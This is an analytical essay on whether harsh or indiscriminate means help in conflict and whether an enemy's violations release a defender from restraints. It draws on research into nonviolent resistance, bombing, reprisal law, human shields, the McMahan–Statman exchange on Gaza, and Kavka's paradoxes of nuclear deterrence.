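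East Timor supports his point about publicity, even against an extremely ruthless occupier. Indonesia invaded in 1975. According to Stephan and Chenoweth, the invasion and annexation killed close to a third of the indigenous population. By 1980 the Indonesian army had destroyed the armed resistance. From 1988 young Timorese organised protests timed for visits by the Pope and foreign officials. On 12 November 1991 Indonesian troops fired on a peaceful funeral procession in Dili, the capital, and killed more than 200 people. Much larger massacres had gone almost unnoticed abroad, but a British film-maker was at this one with a camera. The next year the US Congress cut off funds for training Indonesian officers. In 1999 Indonesia allowed a referendum, and almost 80 per cent of voters chose independence.

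Suharto, the dictator who ordered the invasion, fell the year before the vote, so it is hard to know whether the Timorese could have won against him. The case still suggests that a ruler who is willing to tolerate a massacre may depend on foreign governments that object to one, or at least whose voters do.

Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, denies that nonviolent campaigns win mainly against regimes that are weak or reluctant to use mass violence. Most regimes respond to a serious mass movement with brute force, and even larger crowds often then protest. Omar al-Bashir of Sudan, who had overseen the massacre of hundreds of thousands of people in Darfur, fell after a popular uprising in April 2019. But Bashar al-Assad answered a nonviolent movement in Syria in 2011 with his army, and later with chemical weapons, and stayed in power until 2024. Ruthlessness alone cannot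 explain the different outcomes, since both men were ruthless.

A ruler may also care about some of his subjects and not others. *Resistance Is Not Futile* (2026) compares campaigns by ethnic groups excluded from power with campaigns by privileged groups. The excluded groups succeeded less often, as one would expect if rulers find their suffering easier to ignore. But they did better with nonviolent tactics than with violent ones.

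### Why success rates have fallen

Both nonviolent and violent campaigns have become less successful. Chenoweth counted 565 campaigns that began and ended between 1900 and 2019, of which 51 per cent of the nonviolent and 26 per cent of the violent ones succeeded. Among campaigns since 2010, fewer than 34 per cent of the nonviolent and only 8 per cent of the violent ones succeeded. Nonviolent campaigns therefore went from twice as successful as violent ones to about four times as successful, although the gap remained roughly 25 percentage points. In terms of the formula, violence added nothing to the chance of success, either over the whole period or in the harder recent years.

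More recent assessments are bleaker. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy have lost since 2010. That figure covers only such movements, so it is not directly comparable with Chenoweth's.

Governments may have become harder to beat without becoming more ruthless. Maksimovic's *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?* (2026) argues that the theory of nonviolent struggle is "out of date" rather than broken, because regimes have adapted their repression. *Outpaced by Autocrats?* (2026), a Review of Democracy interview with Maksimovic and Jamila Raqib, who runs the Albert Einstein Institution, similarly argues that regimes have studied the movements closely and that the movements have fallen behind. Chenoweth describes how regimes infiltrate a movement and provoke it into violence before it has built broad support. A government that uses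 informers instead of tanks may kill fewer people and still be more likely to survive.

Chenoweth puts more of the blame on the movements themselves. In the 1990s the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population at its peak, but since 2010 it has involved 1.3 per cent. Recent movements also rely too much on demonstrations and neglect general strikes, which disrupt a regime more. If this is the main cause, the fall in success rates is weak evidence about ruthless opponents.

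### Violence against civilians in war

Research on bombing comes closer to testing harsh means. Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996) covers more than thirty air campaigns, from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991. He distinguishes punishment, which hurts civilians to make their government give in, from denial, which destroys the forces and supplies that the government's military strategy depends on. Denial sometimes worked, but punishment almost never did. *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (Horowitz and Reiter, 2001) tested similar ideas statistically on attempts to coerce governments from the air between 1917 and 1999. Governments were more likely to give in when their armed forces were more vulnerable to bombing, but the vulnerability of their civilians made no difference.

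These results fit the distinction between disabling an enemy and coercing him. But there have been few such campaigns, and in several of the largest, including the bombing of Germany, the attackers hit cities, factories and railways at the same time, which makes the effects of each hard to separate.

In a 2007 article, Alexander Downes found that harsh means did work in the Boer War of 1899–1902. The British burned farms and confined Boer women and children in camps, where more than 20,000 of them died. The guerrillas, short of food and afraid for their families, surrendered. Downes thinks such methods are more likely to work where the population is small and the guerrillas have no outside refuge. The Boers also cared deeply about the people in the camps, so the case is consistent with the premise that harsh means work better against an enemy who cares about his own people. But cutting off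 the guerrillas' food also made them less able to fight, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from fear.

Two studies of guerrilla war reach opposite results. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), by Jason Lyall, compares Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005, often more or less at random, with similar villages that were not shelled. Insurgent attacks fell by about 24 per cent in the shelled villages relative to the others. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011), by Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas, uses American records of who controlled each South Vietnamese hamlet in 1969 and finds that bombing shifted control towards the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents.

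The two studies measured different things. A drop in attacks from a ruined village doesn't show that insurgents have lost the loyalty of everyone who remains, because they may have moved elsewhere or have nothing left nearby to attack. Insurgents also had much less room to hide in Chechnya than in South Vietnam, which had supply routes from the north. Together, the results show that indiscriminate violence sometimes suppresses resistance and sometimes strengthens it. Neither study shows how a guerrilla leader's indifference to the villagers would change the result.

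### The campaigns that never happened

These figures cover only campaigns that took place and somebody noticed. Ruthless governments frighten off weak challengers and crush others before anyone hears of them, so the recorded campaigns against these governments are likely to be unusually strong.

Historical records can overstate how often resistance to ruthless governments succeeds, because they miss groups that were crushed in secret. Suppose 100 groups plan to resist a mild government. Eighty grow large enough for historians to notice, and 40 succeed. Another 100 plan to resist a ruthless government, whose police break up 90 of them in secret. Five of the remaining ten succeed. Historians will record a success rate of 50 per cent in both countries and may conclude that ruthlessness makes no difference, although the actual rates were 40 per cent and 5 per cent. Orwell asked whether there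 was a Gandhi in Russia at the time, and these records would omit him even if he existed.

Stephan and Chenoweth call the campaigns missing from their data the major limitation of their study. They asked experts to look for overlooked failures, but experts cannot list movements they never heard of. Dworschak cites a search by Fabrice Lehoucq that found thirteen missing South American campaigns. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria for inclusion.

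Much of the data on armed campaigns came from a list of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, so it too leaves out some failures, such as rebels whom the police arrest while they are still acquiring weapons. Dworschak argues that failed nonviolent campaigns are easier to overlook than failed armed ones, since violence attracts attention. If he is right, the record exaggerates the advantage of nonviolence, probably most under regimes that make their opponents disappear.

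Selection can also make harsh means look less effective than they are, if they are used mostly when success is already unlikely. Downes found in *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008) that states often turn to killing civilians out of desperation, when a war has become long and costly. Some of those wars would have gone badly whatever the state did. Abrahms compares terrorism's 7 per cent success rate with 34 per cent for economic sanctions, but sanctions are usually imposed by powerful states, while terrorism is usually used by small groups with few other options.

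### How far the evidence supports each premise

The evidence is fairly strong that attacking civilians seldom makes any government give in. Studies of terrorism and of bombing both support this, although they use different methods and concern very different attackers. Only weak evidence suggests that such attacks work even less well against ruthless governments. Eubank and Weinberg's map of attacks supports this indirectly, but Abrahms's work on liberal states counts against it.

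Repression seems to make restrained means less likely to succeed, and the failures missing from the record suggest that the true effect is larger than the recorded one. But the evidence is divided on whether repression reduces their chance of success more than it reduces that of harsh means. Most of the evidence also compares unarmed movements with armed ones, so it is of little help in judging whether a defender with an army would gain anything by attacking civilians.

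Attacks on civilians appear unlikely to work, but the chance may not be zero. They can't add more to the chance of success than their total chance of working. Abrahms's civilian-targeting groups achieved none of their 28 aims, but if those aims were independent trials, that record would still be compatible with a true success rate of about one in ten. Under the formula, a one in ten chance of saving 10,000 people would be worth 1,000, easily enough to outweigh the 250 assigned to the market bombing, though the chance would still be too small for Cassam's test. A defender who relies on the formula therefore needs evidence about his particular enemy, such as who in the government would mind the bombing and whether they could change its policy.

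## Whether the enemy's violations release the defender

People who defend harsh means often talk less about what those means will achieve than about what the enemy has already done. An army accused of shelling a hospital may answer that the enemy shelled hospitals first. This could be an argument from forfeiture, that people who shell hospitals lose their own protection, or from reciprocity, that the ban was a bargain the enemy ended by breaking it. Forfeiture depends on what particular people have done, while reciprocity depends on dealings between the two sides, so the two arguments would remove protection from different people.

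### Who has forfeited anything

Forfeiture is most plausible when applied to the people who commit the violations. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel that killed more than 1,100 people, most of them civilians. In *A Reply to Statman's Defense of Israel's War in Gaza*, McMahan (2025) holds that any member who might take part in another such massacre is liable to lethal attack. Some members do jobs too minor to make them liable, but Israeli soldiers can't normally tell them apart from the rest. McMahan adds that people who belong to a terrorist organisation have no legitimate complaint if soldiers kill them without knowing their rank.

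Some supporters of Israel's war in Gaza extend the argument to civilians, because many Gazans voted for Hamas in 2006. McMahan (2024), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel’s Invasion of Gaza, 2023–2024*, notes that 47.3 per cent of Gaza's civilians were children and that Gaza had held no election since. In a poll that ended the day before Hamas's attack, about two in three Gazans expressed little or no trust in Hamas. He also argues that anyone who holds Gazan civilians liable for what Hamas does will find it hard to deny that Israeli civilians are liable to even greater harm. Israelis have far more control over their government than Gazans have over Hamas, and in February 2024, 68 per cent of Israeli Jews told pollsters that they opposed letting food and medicine into Gaza.

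A weaker version is that civilians share a little of the responsibility, so a little of the harm they suffer needs no further justification. McMahan allows for this kind of justification, in which liability justifies part of a harm and the rest must be justified as the lesser evil. But a child has no liability, and an adult who would risk his life by defying his rulers cannot have much.

The rules of war already let a defender attack enemy fighters, so he hardly needs the forfeiture argument to justify doing so. The argument matters more for the restraints that protect those fighters, such as the ban on torturing prisoners.

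### The torturer's complaint

Suppose the defender captures an officer who has freely tortured prisoners and proposes to torture him. Anyone who suffers a wrong has grounds to complain, yet the officer seems to have none, because he has done the same wrong to others. Smilansky, who calls this the paradox of moral complaint, finds strong reasons on both sides and concludes that ordinary moral views on the question are paradoxical.

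Shaham (2011), in *Is There a Paradox of Moral Complaint?*, defends the wrongdoer's right to complain, partly by considering people who have already been punished for what they did. If guards beat a violent criminal who is serving a just sentence, and everyone dismisses his complaint because of his crimes, he suffers a further sanction that no court imposed. Shaham also argues that a right is worth much less to a person who may not protest when others violate it. Her point about double punishment is good, but it does not apply to a newly captured officer whom nobody has yet punished.

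Piovarchy (2020), in *A Second-Personal Solution to the Paradox of Moral Complaint*, argues that a wrongdoer loses the right to have other people respect his demands, because he has shown that he does not treat their demands as having any authority over him. But he keeps his dignity as a human being, which gives other people reasons not to wrong him whether or not he is in a position to demand anything. On this view, the captors may ignore the officer's protests but may not torture him.

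*Moral Constraint and Complaint* (2008), a blog post on the paradox, separates the two questions in the same way. A car thief may have no standing to complain when somebody steals his car, and a torturer may have none when somebody tortures him, but torturing him is presumably still wrong. Nor does a lack of sympathy for people make it permissible to harm them. In *Thinking Big, Thinking Small*, Lang (2009) discusses another of Smilansky's puzzles, in which several virulent racists die in a traffic accident. The people they hated need not feel sorry, but the racists did not deserve to die, and nobody would have been entitled to cut their brakes.

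Smilansky has since explored a more radical idea, "Designer Ethics", which holds that people's own moral views help determine how others ought to treat them. Since utilitarians are more willing than others to sacrifice people for the greater good, perhaps they should be the first to be sacrificed. He grants that the idea has many drawbacks but thinks it deserves a significant role. In war, it might let the captors treat the officer by his own code if he sincerely believes that prisoners have no rights. But they would have to know what he believes, and a government's ideology is poor evidence of what its conscripts think. The idea does not justify mistreating a four-year-old, who has no views about the treatment of prisoners.

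So forfeiture loosens few restraints. It may reduce what a cruel enemy can demand for himself, but it doesn't change what the defender owes the civilians around him.

### From a bargain to a standing duty

Reciprocity promises to reach further, since a breach that ended the bargain would also end its promises about people who did nothing wrong.

Early treaties on the conduct of war followed this pattern. The Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare applied only if every state in the war had joined it, so if one state that hadn't joined entered the war, the convention could cease to apply to all of them. Customary law also allowed reprisals, which are normally unlawful acts committed to make the enemy stop its own violations. Under the conditions lawyers came to attach, the enemy must have committed a serious violation, and milder remedies, including a warning, must have failed. The reprisal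 must be roughly in proportion to the violation, a senior authority must order it, and it must end when the enemy complies.

These conditions separate reprisal from revenge, but none of them requires that the person who suffers the reprisal has done anything wrong. Abraham Lincoln faced this problem during the American Civil War. After the Confederacy threatened to enslave or execute captured Black soldiers, he ordered in July 1863 that a Confederate prisoner be executed for every Union soldier killed in violation of the laws of war. By Frederick Douglass's account, Lincoln told him that he would gladly punish the guilty men if he could catch them, but that hanging others for their crime was "revolting to his feelings". His government rarely carried out the order.

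Reprisals can also fail to stop the enemy's violations. The 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war banned reprisals against prisoners, and it continued to bind its members towards one another even when an outsider joined the war. In October 1942 Germany nevertheless shackled more than a thousand prisoners, most of them Canadians captured in the raid on Dieppe, because the raiders had carried orders to tie captives' hands. Britain and Canada shackled the same number of Germans. Germany then shackled three times as many. Britain and Canada stopped shackling prisoners in December, but Germany continued for most of another year.

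The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 went further by requiring their members to respect them "in all circumstances" and extending the ban on reprisals to the wounded, the shipwrecked and civilians in enemy hands. Some reciprocity remained, because a member had to apply the Conventions to a state outside them only if that state accepted and applied them too. The ban also did not yet cover civilians living in enemy cities within range of bombers, who were the most exposed to modern reprisals. Additional Protocol I of 1977 forbids reprisals against them as well, and provides that one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians.

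The most forceful statement of the newer view came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in January 2000. Zoran Kupreškić and five other Bosnian Croats were on trial over the April 1993 attack on the village of Ahmići, where Croat forces killed more than 100 Muslim civilians. The defence pointed to atrocities by Muslim forces against Croats, but the judges held that these were no excuse. In a passage that Benvenisti (2006) quotes in *Human Dignity in Combat*, they said that humanitarian rules, unlike commercial treaties, do not rest on an exchange of interests. The rules were "primarily designed to benefit individuals qua human beings", and the judges likened them to Kant's categorical imperative, which binds a person whatever other people do.

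The judges also held that customary law had come to forbid reprisals against civilians, even by states that had never joined the Protocol. Many lawyers doubted this, since several states had plainly not accepted such a rule. In 2007 another panel of the same tribunal tried Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader whose forces had fired cluster rockets into Zagreb. The panel tested the attack against the old conditions for a reprisal and found that the attack did not meet them. This test would have been unnecessary if reprisals against civilians were always unlawful.

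The United Kingdom had ratified the Protocol in 1998 with a reservation on this point. If an enemy makes serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, Britain considers itself entitled to take measures that the Protocol would otherwise forbid, solely to compel the enemy to stop. It must first give a formal warning, and the decision must come from the highest level of government. The measures must not be disproportionate to the enemy's violations or breach the 1949 Conventions, and they must end when the violations do. The United States has never ratified the Protocol. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser in the late 1980s, objected that the ban on reprisals would remove a deterrent to attacks on civilians.

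Watts (2009) traces this history in *Reciprocity and the Law of War* and concludes that reciprocity still shapes the law much more than people suppose. He distinguishes two forms. One limits the law to conflicts between sides that have made parallel legal commitments, as the Hague Convention did. The other lets a side suspend its observance when its opponent breaches the law. The British reservation fits his account well because it restores, in limited form, something the treaty's text rules out.

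Even under the reservation, the enemy's violations do not in themselves release Britain. They only trigger the permission to take reprisals. The prospect of ending the violations is meant to justify the reprisal, and this argument about incentives fails if the enemy will not respond. The old law of reprisals also gives no defence to a defender who bombs a city merely because the enemy bombed one first.

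The bargain also looks odd from the point of view of the people it covers. Companies that break a contract with each other lose what they themselves were promised, but when two governments stop sparing hospitals, the protection is lost by patients who neither made the agreement nor broke it. If a patient in the enemy's capital has his own claim not to be attacked, his government cannot forfeit it for him.

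### An enemy who never joined the bargain

The law of war makes assumptions about the enemy that do not hold for some enemies. Osiel, in *The End of Reciprocity*, observes that the Geneva Conventions' protections for prisoners assume, among other things, an enemy who reasons from means to ends. He asks what happens to the law when a state cannot assume this, and whether traditional humanitarian law now prevents fresh thinking about terrorism.

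Asa Kasher, a philosopher who helped write the Israeli army's code of ethics, has argued that reciprocity has failed in wars against terrorist organisations. The conventions of war developed between states that could each expect the other to observe them. A state can't expect this of a terrorist organisation that sets out to kill civilians, so it has lost one reason for keeping the conventions. Kasher thinks the state must still respect human dignity, which limits what it may do. But in 2005 he and Amos Yadlin, then an Israeli general, proposed an order of priorities for fighting terror. Stressing that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, they ranked the lives of the state's own soldiers above those of uninvolved people in territory the state does not control.

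Their opponents deny that the enemy's conduct can lower the standard. Under Walzer and Margalit's "as-if" rule, the subject of *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality*, a state must give enemy civilians the same weight as its own. In the editorial that set off their exchange with Kasher and Yadlin, they imagined that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, had seized an Israeli border kibbutz, where it either held the residents captive or had brought in Lebanese villagers after the residents left. Walzer and Margalit thought Israel should accept no greater risk of killing the villagers than it would of killing its own people.

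Benvenisti takes a position between the two. He argues that human dignity requires an army to try to reduce harm to enemy civilians, so the duty holds even when the enemy violates its own obligations. But he concludes that an army has no general duty to expose its soldiers to greater danger to spare enemy civilians, because a state is not responsible for actively protecting them. Some specific rules do require soldiers to take risks.

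Kasher may well be right that reciprocity has failed. Some rules of war depend on it, such as those for truces and prisoner exchanges, which make little sense with an enemy who uses the white flag to stage ambushes. The rule against killing civilians does not depend on reciprocity, and Kasher himself appeals to dignity as well. He and Walzer disagree mainly about how much danger a conscript should face to spare a stranger, which is just as hard to decide when the enemy follows every rule.

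### Human shields

The argument from the enemy's violations is strongest when the enemy uses civilians as shields. Additional Protocol I forbids either side to shield military targets with civilians, and the statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime. It is harder to say what the other army may do in response. Barring attacks on shielded targets gives commanders who are willing to use shields an advantage over those who are not, but allowing the attacks means killing people who may have been forced to stand there.

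Most people would like to give the shields some weight, but less than other civilians. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, thinks that an army assessing whether civilian losses are excessive should make allowance for the enemy's use of shields. Suppose that a rocket crew will kill 20 people in the small country unless its army destroys the launcher, and that the army regards up to five civilian deaths as proportionate. An enemy commander can protect the launcher by chaining six villagers to it, or eleven if the army counts each shield as half a person. Where villagers are plentiful, he still has a reason to take shields, and the discount gives him a reason to take more of them.

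If the army ignored the shields altogether, they would no longer protect the launcher. But the commander might still benefit, because pictures of dead villagers can bring him recruits and turn foreign governments against the small country. McMahan quotes a related remark by Walzer, that Israel "loses politically on account of the civilian deaths it causes". An enemy ruthless enough to want his own civilians dead on camera may therefore benefit from shields however much weight the defender gives them.

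The incentive argument also leaves out the human shield's own claim not to be killed. Walzer thinks Hamas, by hiding among civilians, takes on the responsibility for their deaths. McMahan answers with the case of a murderer who holds an innocent person in front of him. Shooting through that person is no easier to justify than killing a bystander by accident, and may be harder. However guilty the murderer is, the hostage keeps the right to life. Walzer's own kibbutz test seems to support McMahan. If Hezbollah's captives were Israelis, few people in Israel would think Hezbollah's responsibility for the danger settled whether to bomb them.

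Germany's Constitutional Court took a strict view of a similar case in February 2006, when it struck down a statute that authorised the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner that terrorists were using as a weapon. It did so partly because the state would be treating the passengers as mere objects in an operation to save other people. Passengers in that situation would probably die within minutes anyway, unlike most human shields.

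The ordinary rules still allow the small country's army to destroy the shielded launcher if the expected deaths are not excessive, but the army must look for a way that kills fewer people, such as using a smaller bomb or attacking after dark, when the guards let the villagers go home. Sometimes the best alternative is to send soldiers, which raises the dispute between Kasher and Walzer again. Prosecuting the commander after the war would make him bear the consequences of his crime, but the prospect of a trial will do little to deter an enemy who expects to win or to die.

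### Two philosophers on Gaza

McMahan and Daniel Statman argued over these questions in the journal *Analyse & Kritik* in 2024 and 2025. McMahan first argued that Israel's war in Gaza was neither necessary nor proportionate, and that Hamas's war was also unjust. Statman replied that a state facing more than a minor threat need not show before going to war that the war as a whole will be proportionate, and McMahan then responded to him.

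Statman rules out deliberate attacks on civilians, even in response to Hamas's atrocities, except in a supreme emergency, which he leaves aside. His claim concerns civilians who die as a side effect of attacks on military targets. He argues that no threatened country would surrender just because winning would kill too many enemy civilians, and that a morality nobody will follow cannot guide anyone. He also thinks it would be unfair to ask a country to surrender for that reason. If China tried to seize Taiwan and had placed its bases next to housing, a strict rule on civilian deaths might oblige the Taiwanese to submit. Worse, the rule would reward any regime that hid its weapons under apartment blocks. Statman would therefore exempt countries from counting the civilians whom an enemy uses as shields.

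McMahan imagines a murderer about to kill a woman whose only defence would also kill 50 children standing around him. He thinks it would be monstrous for her to use it, whether or not the murderer gathered the children there on purpose. Wrongdoers could exploit such a limit, but McMahan replies that this cannot show that the limit does not exist, since they can exploit almost any scruple.

Statman and McMahan also disagree about how to measure the threat from a ruthless enemy. Statman cites Hamas's founding charter and the massacre as evidence that Israel faced mass murder and expulsion, a worse threat than Ukraine faced from Russia. McMahan agrees that Hamas's aims are evil, but argues that the gravity of a threat also depends on the enemy's chances of achieving his aims. He imagines a man armed with a toothpick who intends to kill every Israeli Jew and would do so if nobody resisted. The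 man does not pose a threat of mass murder, because he has no means of carrying it out.

McMahan estimates the actual threat using assumptions that favour Israel. He supposes that Israeli forces killed only 24,000 civilians in the first year of the war, and that Israel may kill five Gazan civilians as a side effect of saving one of its own, a ratio he thinks far too permissive. Even on these assumptions, the war would have had to save 4,800 Israeli civilians to justify those deaths. Hamas had killed 27 in four earlier wars between 2008 and 2021. McMahan concludes that better border defences, more troops and better use of intelligence would have protected Israelis with far fewer deaths, especially if Israel had also moved towards a Palestinian state.

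Statman has a fair reply to part of this. Israel had spent about $1.1 billion on a barrier with sensors and an underground wall, but Hamas got through it on 7 October. Anyone who had relied on the figure of 27 the day before would have badly underestimated the danger. McMahan blames the government's complacency, but a defender may reasonably think his country could become complacent again. Statman also counts what McMahan leaves out, such as the 200,000 or more Israelis who had left their homes near the borders with Gaza and Lebanon, and the danger from Hezbollah and Iran.

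McMahan accepts that the devastation of Gaza will probably deter Hamas and others. Mousa Abu Marzouk, a senior Hamas official, said in 2025 that he would not have supported the October 7 attack if he had known what it would do to Gaza. But McMahan argues that much of what made the devastation frightening was the killing of civilians, and that using the deaths of innocent people to influence their leaders, or anyone else's, is terrorism. He holds that the deterrent value of those deaths may count in the war's favour if they are a side effect, but cannot be the reason for causing them.

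Statman's strongest objection may be that nobody can calculate proportionality. He and several colleagues gave specialists in the law and ethics of war examples of attacks on military targets, and the specialists disagreed widely about how many civilian deaths would be proportionate. This is a good reason to distrust fine judgments but a weaker reason to abandon the limit, since people who cannot agree whether ten deaths are too many may still agree that ten thousand are. Statman's exemption has no upper bound once the threat is serious, and his argument about shields would apply equally to 50 children and to 500.

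So McMahan has the stronger position on the principle, because using people as shields does not take away their rights. His verdict on the war also depends on predictions about what Hamas and its allies would have done, and Statman's doubts are more convincing there. In *Moral Responsibility for the Scarcity of Healthcare in Gaza*, McMahan disagrees with writers who hold that Hamas's use of shields justified the near-complete destruction of Gaza's health system. In *Peace in Gaza* (2026), he takes up Quassim Cassam's view that Israel's only viable strategy was to fight until it had crushed Hamas, because Hamas fails five conditions for successful peace talks. McMahan replies that Israel fails them more egregiously, and that talks do not require both sides to meet them.

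### What armies and voters do

In practice, armies seem to follow many of the rules on the condition that the enemy does too. The political scientist James Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) examined how well warring states complied with different parts of the law in the twentieth century. One side's record tended to match the other's, and the match was closer when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified a treaty also kept its rules better than those that had not, but ratification made little difference to other governments.

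The pattern varied with the type of rule. States complied best with the ban on chemical and biological weapons, while their compliance with the rules protecting civilians was among the worst. Morrow's explanation is that a government can keep its gas shells locked up, but any frightened or vengeful soldier with a rifle can kill a civilian against orders. The enemy then has to guess whether the killing was policy. In models of repeated games, a wrong guess can set off a cycle of retaliation. If Morrow is right, a promise to spare civilians only while the enemy does so would often lapse because of crimes the enemy's leaders had not ordered.

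His findings do not show that every matching breach was a response to the other side's. Two armies may both start shelling towns because the war has reached the towns. *Covenants without the Sword* (2006), by Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco, found that states that had signed treaties protecting civilians were no less likely than others to kill civilians on a large scale in wars between states. That suggests the treaties themselves did little for civilians, with or without reciprocity.

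Public opinion may add to the pressure. In *A Clash of Norms?* (2019), Jonathan Chu reported a survey experiment on how Americans thought their country should treat prisoners of war. Respondents were more willing to accept mistreatment if they read that the enemy was mistreating American prisoners, although international law forbids it in either case. They had nothing at stake in a hypothetical war, so their answers may not predict what they would tolerate in a real one. But a government that wants to stay restrained after an enemy atrocity should expect some voters to object.

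Those voters may be thinking about punishment rather than bargains. In *The Fine Line between Interrogation and Retribution* (2009), Kevin Carlsmith and Avani Mehta Sood asked people how harshly interrogators should treat a detainee. The answers closely matched how severely the same people wanted to punish him. They depended on how bad he seemed, and hardly at all on whether respondents expected the interrogation to work.

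## Threatening what it would be wrong to do

A government that refuses to copy its enemy's atrocities may still threaten to do so. If the threat works, nobody dies and the government has kept its restraints in practice. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each stood ready to destroy the other's cities, and many people supported the threat while believing that carrying it out would be mass murder. Walzer wrote that "we threaten evil in order not to do it". McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, calls this idea absurd, because a country could ensure that it never used nuclear weapons by giving them up. But the main purpose of the threat is to stop the enemy from using its own weapons, and disarmament might do that less well.

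A mild threat may not deter a more ruthless enemy, so a defender seems to need a more terrible one. Whether the defender may make such a threat depends partly on whether an intention is wrong only because the intended act would be wrong.

### Kavka's paradoxes

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation whose only reliable protection against a nuclear-armed rival is the threat of retaliation. The nation cannot bluff, because spies or leaks would probably expose it. Yet if the rival attacked anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race. Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation. A defender is in one if he correctly and reasonably believes four things:

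- To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, he probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it occurs.
- This intention would very probably deter the offence.
- Both harms are very large, and the threatened harm is about as great as the offence or smaller.
- If the offence occurred anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

In his later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka replaced the third condition with a requirement that a utilitarian, who judges by results, would strongly favour having the intention, given the probabilities and harms involved. The original condition allows a more destructive threat against a more destructive enemy, but only up to roughly the harm the enemy would do. The revised condition removes that limit, as long as the defender is unlikely to have to carry out the threat.

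Kavka also assumes that when enormous harm and serious injustice are at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected results, as long as this carries at most a small risk of committing an inherently evil act. He adds this condition to accommodate absolutists, who can forbid killing the innocent without forbidding every small risk of it.

It follows that the defender should form the intention to retaliate, though it would be wrong to act on it. This contradicts what Kavka calls the wrongful intentions principle, that intending to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong. The principle seems obvious in ordinary cases. A man who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult, and refrains only because the neighbour stays polite, is nearly as bad as if he had done it. But Kavka argues that the principle doesn't account for the effects an intention can have apart from the act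 intended. Most intentions matter because they lead to actions, but a deterrent intention also affects what somebody else does. If it succeeds, it prevents the situation in which the defender, who may have no wish to retaliate, would act on it.

A rational and good person who knows that he would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate cannot sincerely intend to do it, though a vengeful person can. Kavka concludes that in some situations only someone less good or less rational can do the right thing. A good person may even have a duty to corrupt himself, for example by undergoing a re-education that teaches him to prefer revenge to innocent lives. Kavka suspects that people would admire someone who sincerely tries to do this and fails more than someone who succeeds or someone who refuses to try.

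The defender could instead hand the decision to a more vengeful officer, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. With a machine, nobody has to intend to kill anyone when the time comes. But the people in the enemy's cities are in at least as much danger from a machine as from an officer who might have second thoughts. The wrongful intentions principle therefore seems to miss much of what is wrong with the threat, which is the risk it imposes on those people.

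### Whether a rational plan makes retaliation rational

David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to intend to retaliate, then it is rational to retaliate. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) presents this as a challenge to the central dogma that it is always rational to do what best serves one's own ends. On Gauthier's view, a defender who adopts the best plan has reason to stick to it even after it has failed.

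Kavka's "toxin puzzle" shows the attraction of this view. A rich scholar will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning that would make you ill for a day. The money depends only on the intention, so by morning you would have nothing to gain from drinking. Kavka thinks that drinking would then be irrational, and that you therefore can't form the intention. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, replies that you should be the sort of person who drinks it. You would agree to spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth if that would win you the million, and simply deciding to drink is less trouble.

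But in the same paper Gauthier withdraws his defence of deterrence. Someone who wins the million and drinks the toxin is still better off than if he had never formed the intention, whereas someone who carries out a failed threat is worse off than if he had never made it. Gauthier's example is a farmer who shares the upkeep of a lane with a neighbour and threatens to let it decay if the neighbour stops helping. If the neighbour stops anyway, the farmer can maintain the lane alone, as he would have done without the threat, or carry out the threat and lose the use of the lane. He would have no good reason to let the lane decay, so he cannot rationally and sincerely threaten to do so.

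Gauthier allows policies of making threats. For example, a firm that retaliates against every rival's price cut may lose money on some occasions and still gain overall. This reasoning does not justify what he calls apocalyptic threats, because carrying one out would bring disaster on the person who did so, and no earlier gains from the policy could make up for that. A threat to start an all-out nuclear exchange seems to be a clear example.

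Brams and Kilgour doubted that Gauthier's original theory explained deterrence. They object that a threat is empty, and invites attack, unless the defender has committed himself in advance to carrying it out. Even if Gauthier had been right in 1984, the moral difficulty would remain, because his theory concerns what serves the defender's aims. Although a promise to a neighbour may entitle the neighbour to its fulfilment, a plan to burn a city gives the defender no claim against the children who live there.

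### Good people with terrible intentions

David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, accepts Kavka's paradox but denies that it is a contradiction, because forming an intention to retaliate and retaliating are separate acts, and one can be right while the other is wrong. He extends this to the people who would fire the missiles. If protecting the country really requires them to be ready to commit a useless massacre, each is "benefactor and fiend in one", and there is no need to judge them simply as one or the other.

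Lewis has some sympathy for vengefulness, which he thinks people cannot easily separate from love of their country. But he won't excuse nuclear vengeance, because most of it would fall on people who obeyed the Soviet government out of fear and were themselves its victims.

Lewis then argues that American deterrence did not depend on such an intention. After a nuclear attack, the president would not know how much of the country was left, what weapons the enemy still had, or whether the war could be stopped. A counterattack might destroy unfired missiles or give the country some chance of survival, so nobody could know that it would achieve only revenge. The president and the missile crews could therefore intend to retaliate only if it was right, and only as far as it was right. Lewis thinks this would give the country "deterrence galore", since even an attack aimed strictly at missiles would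 do terrible damage. He adds that a far smaller arsenal had apparently been enough to deter Stalin.

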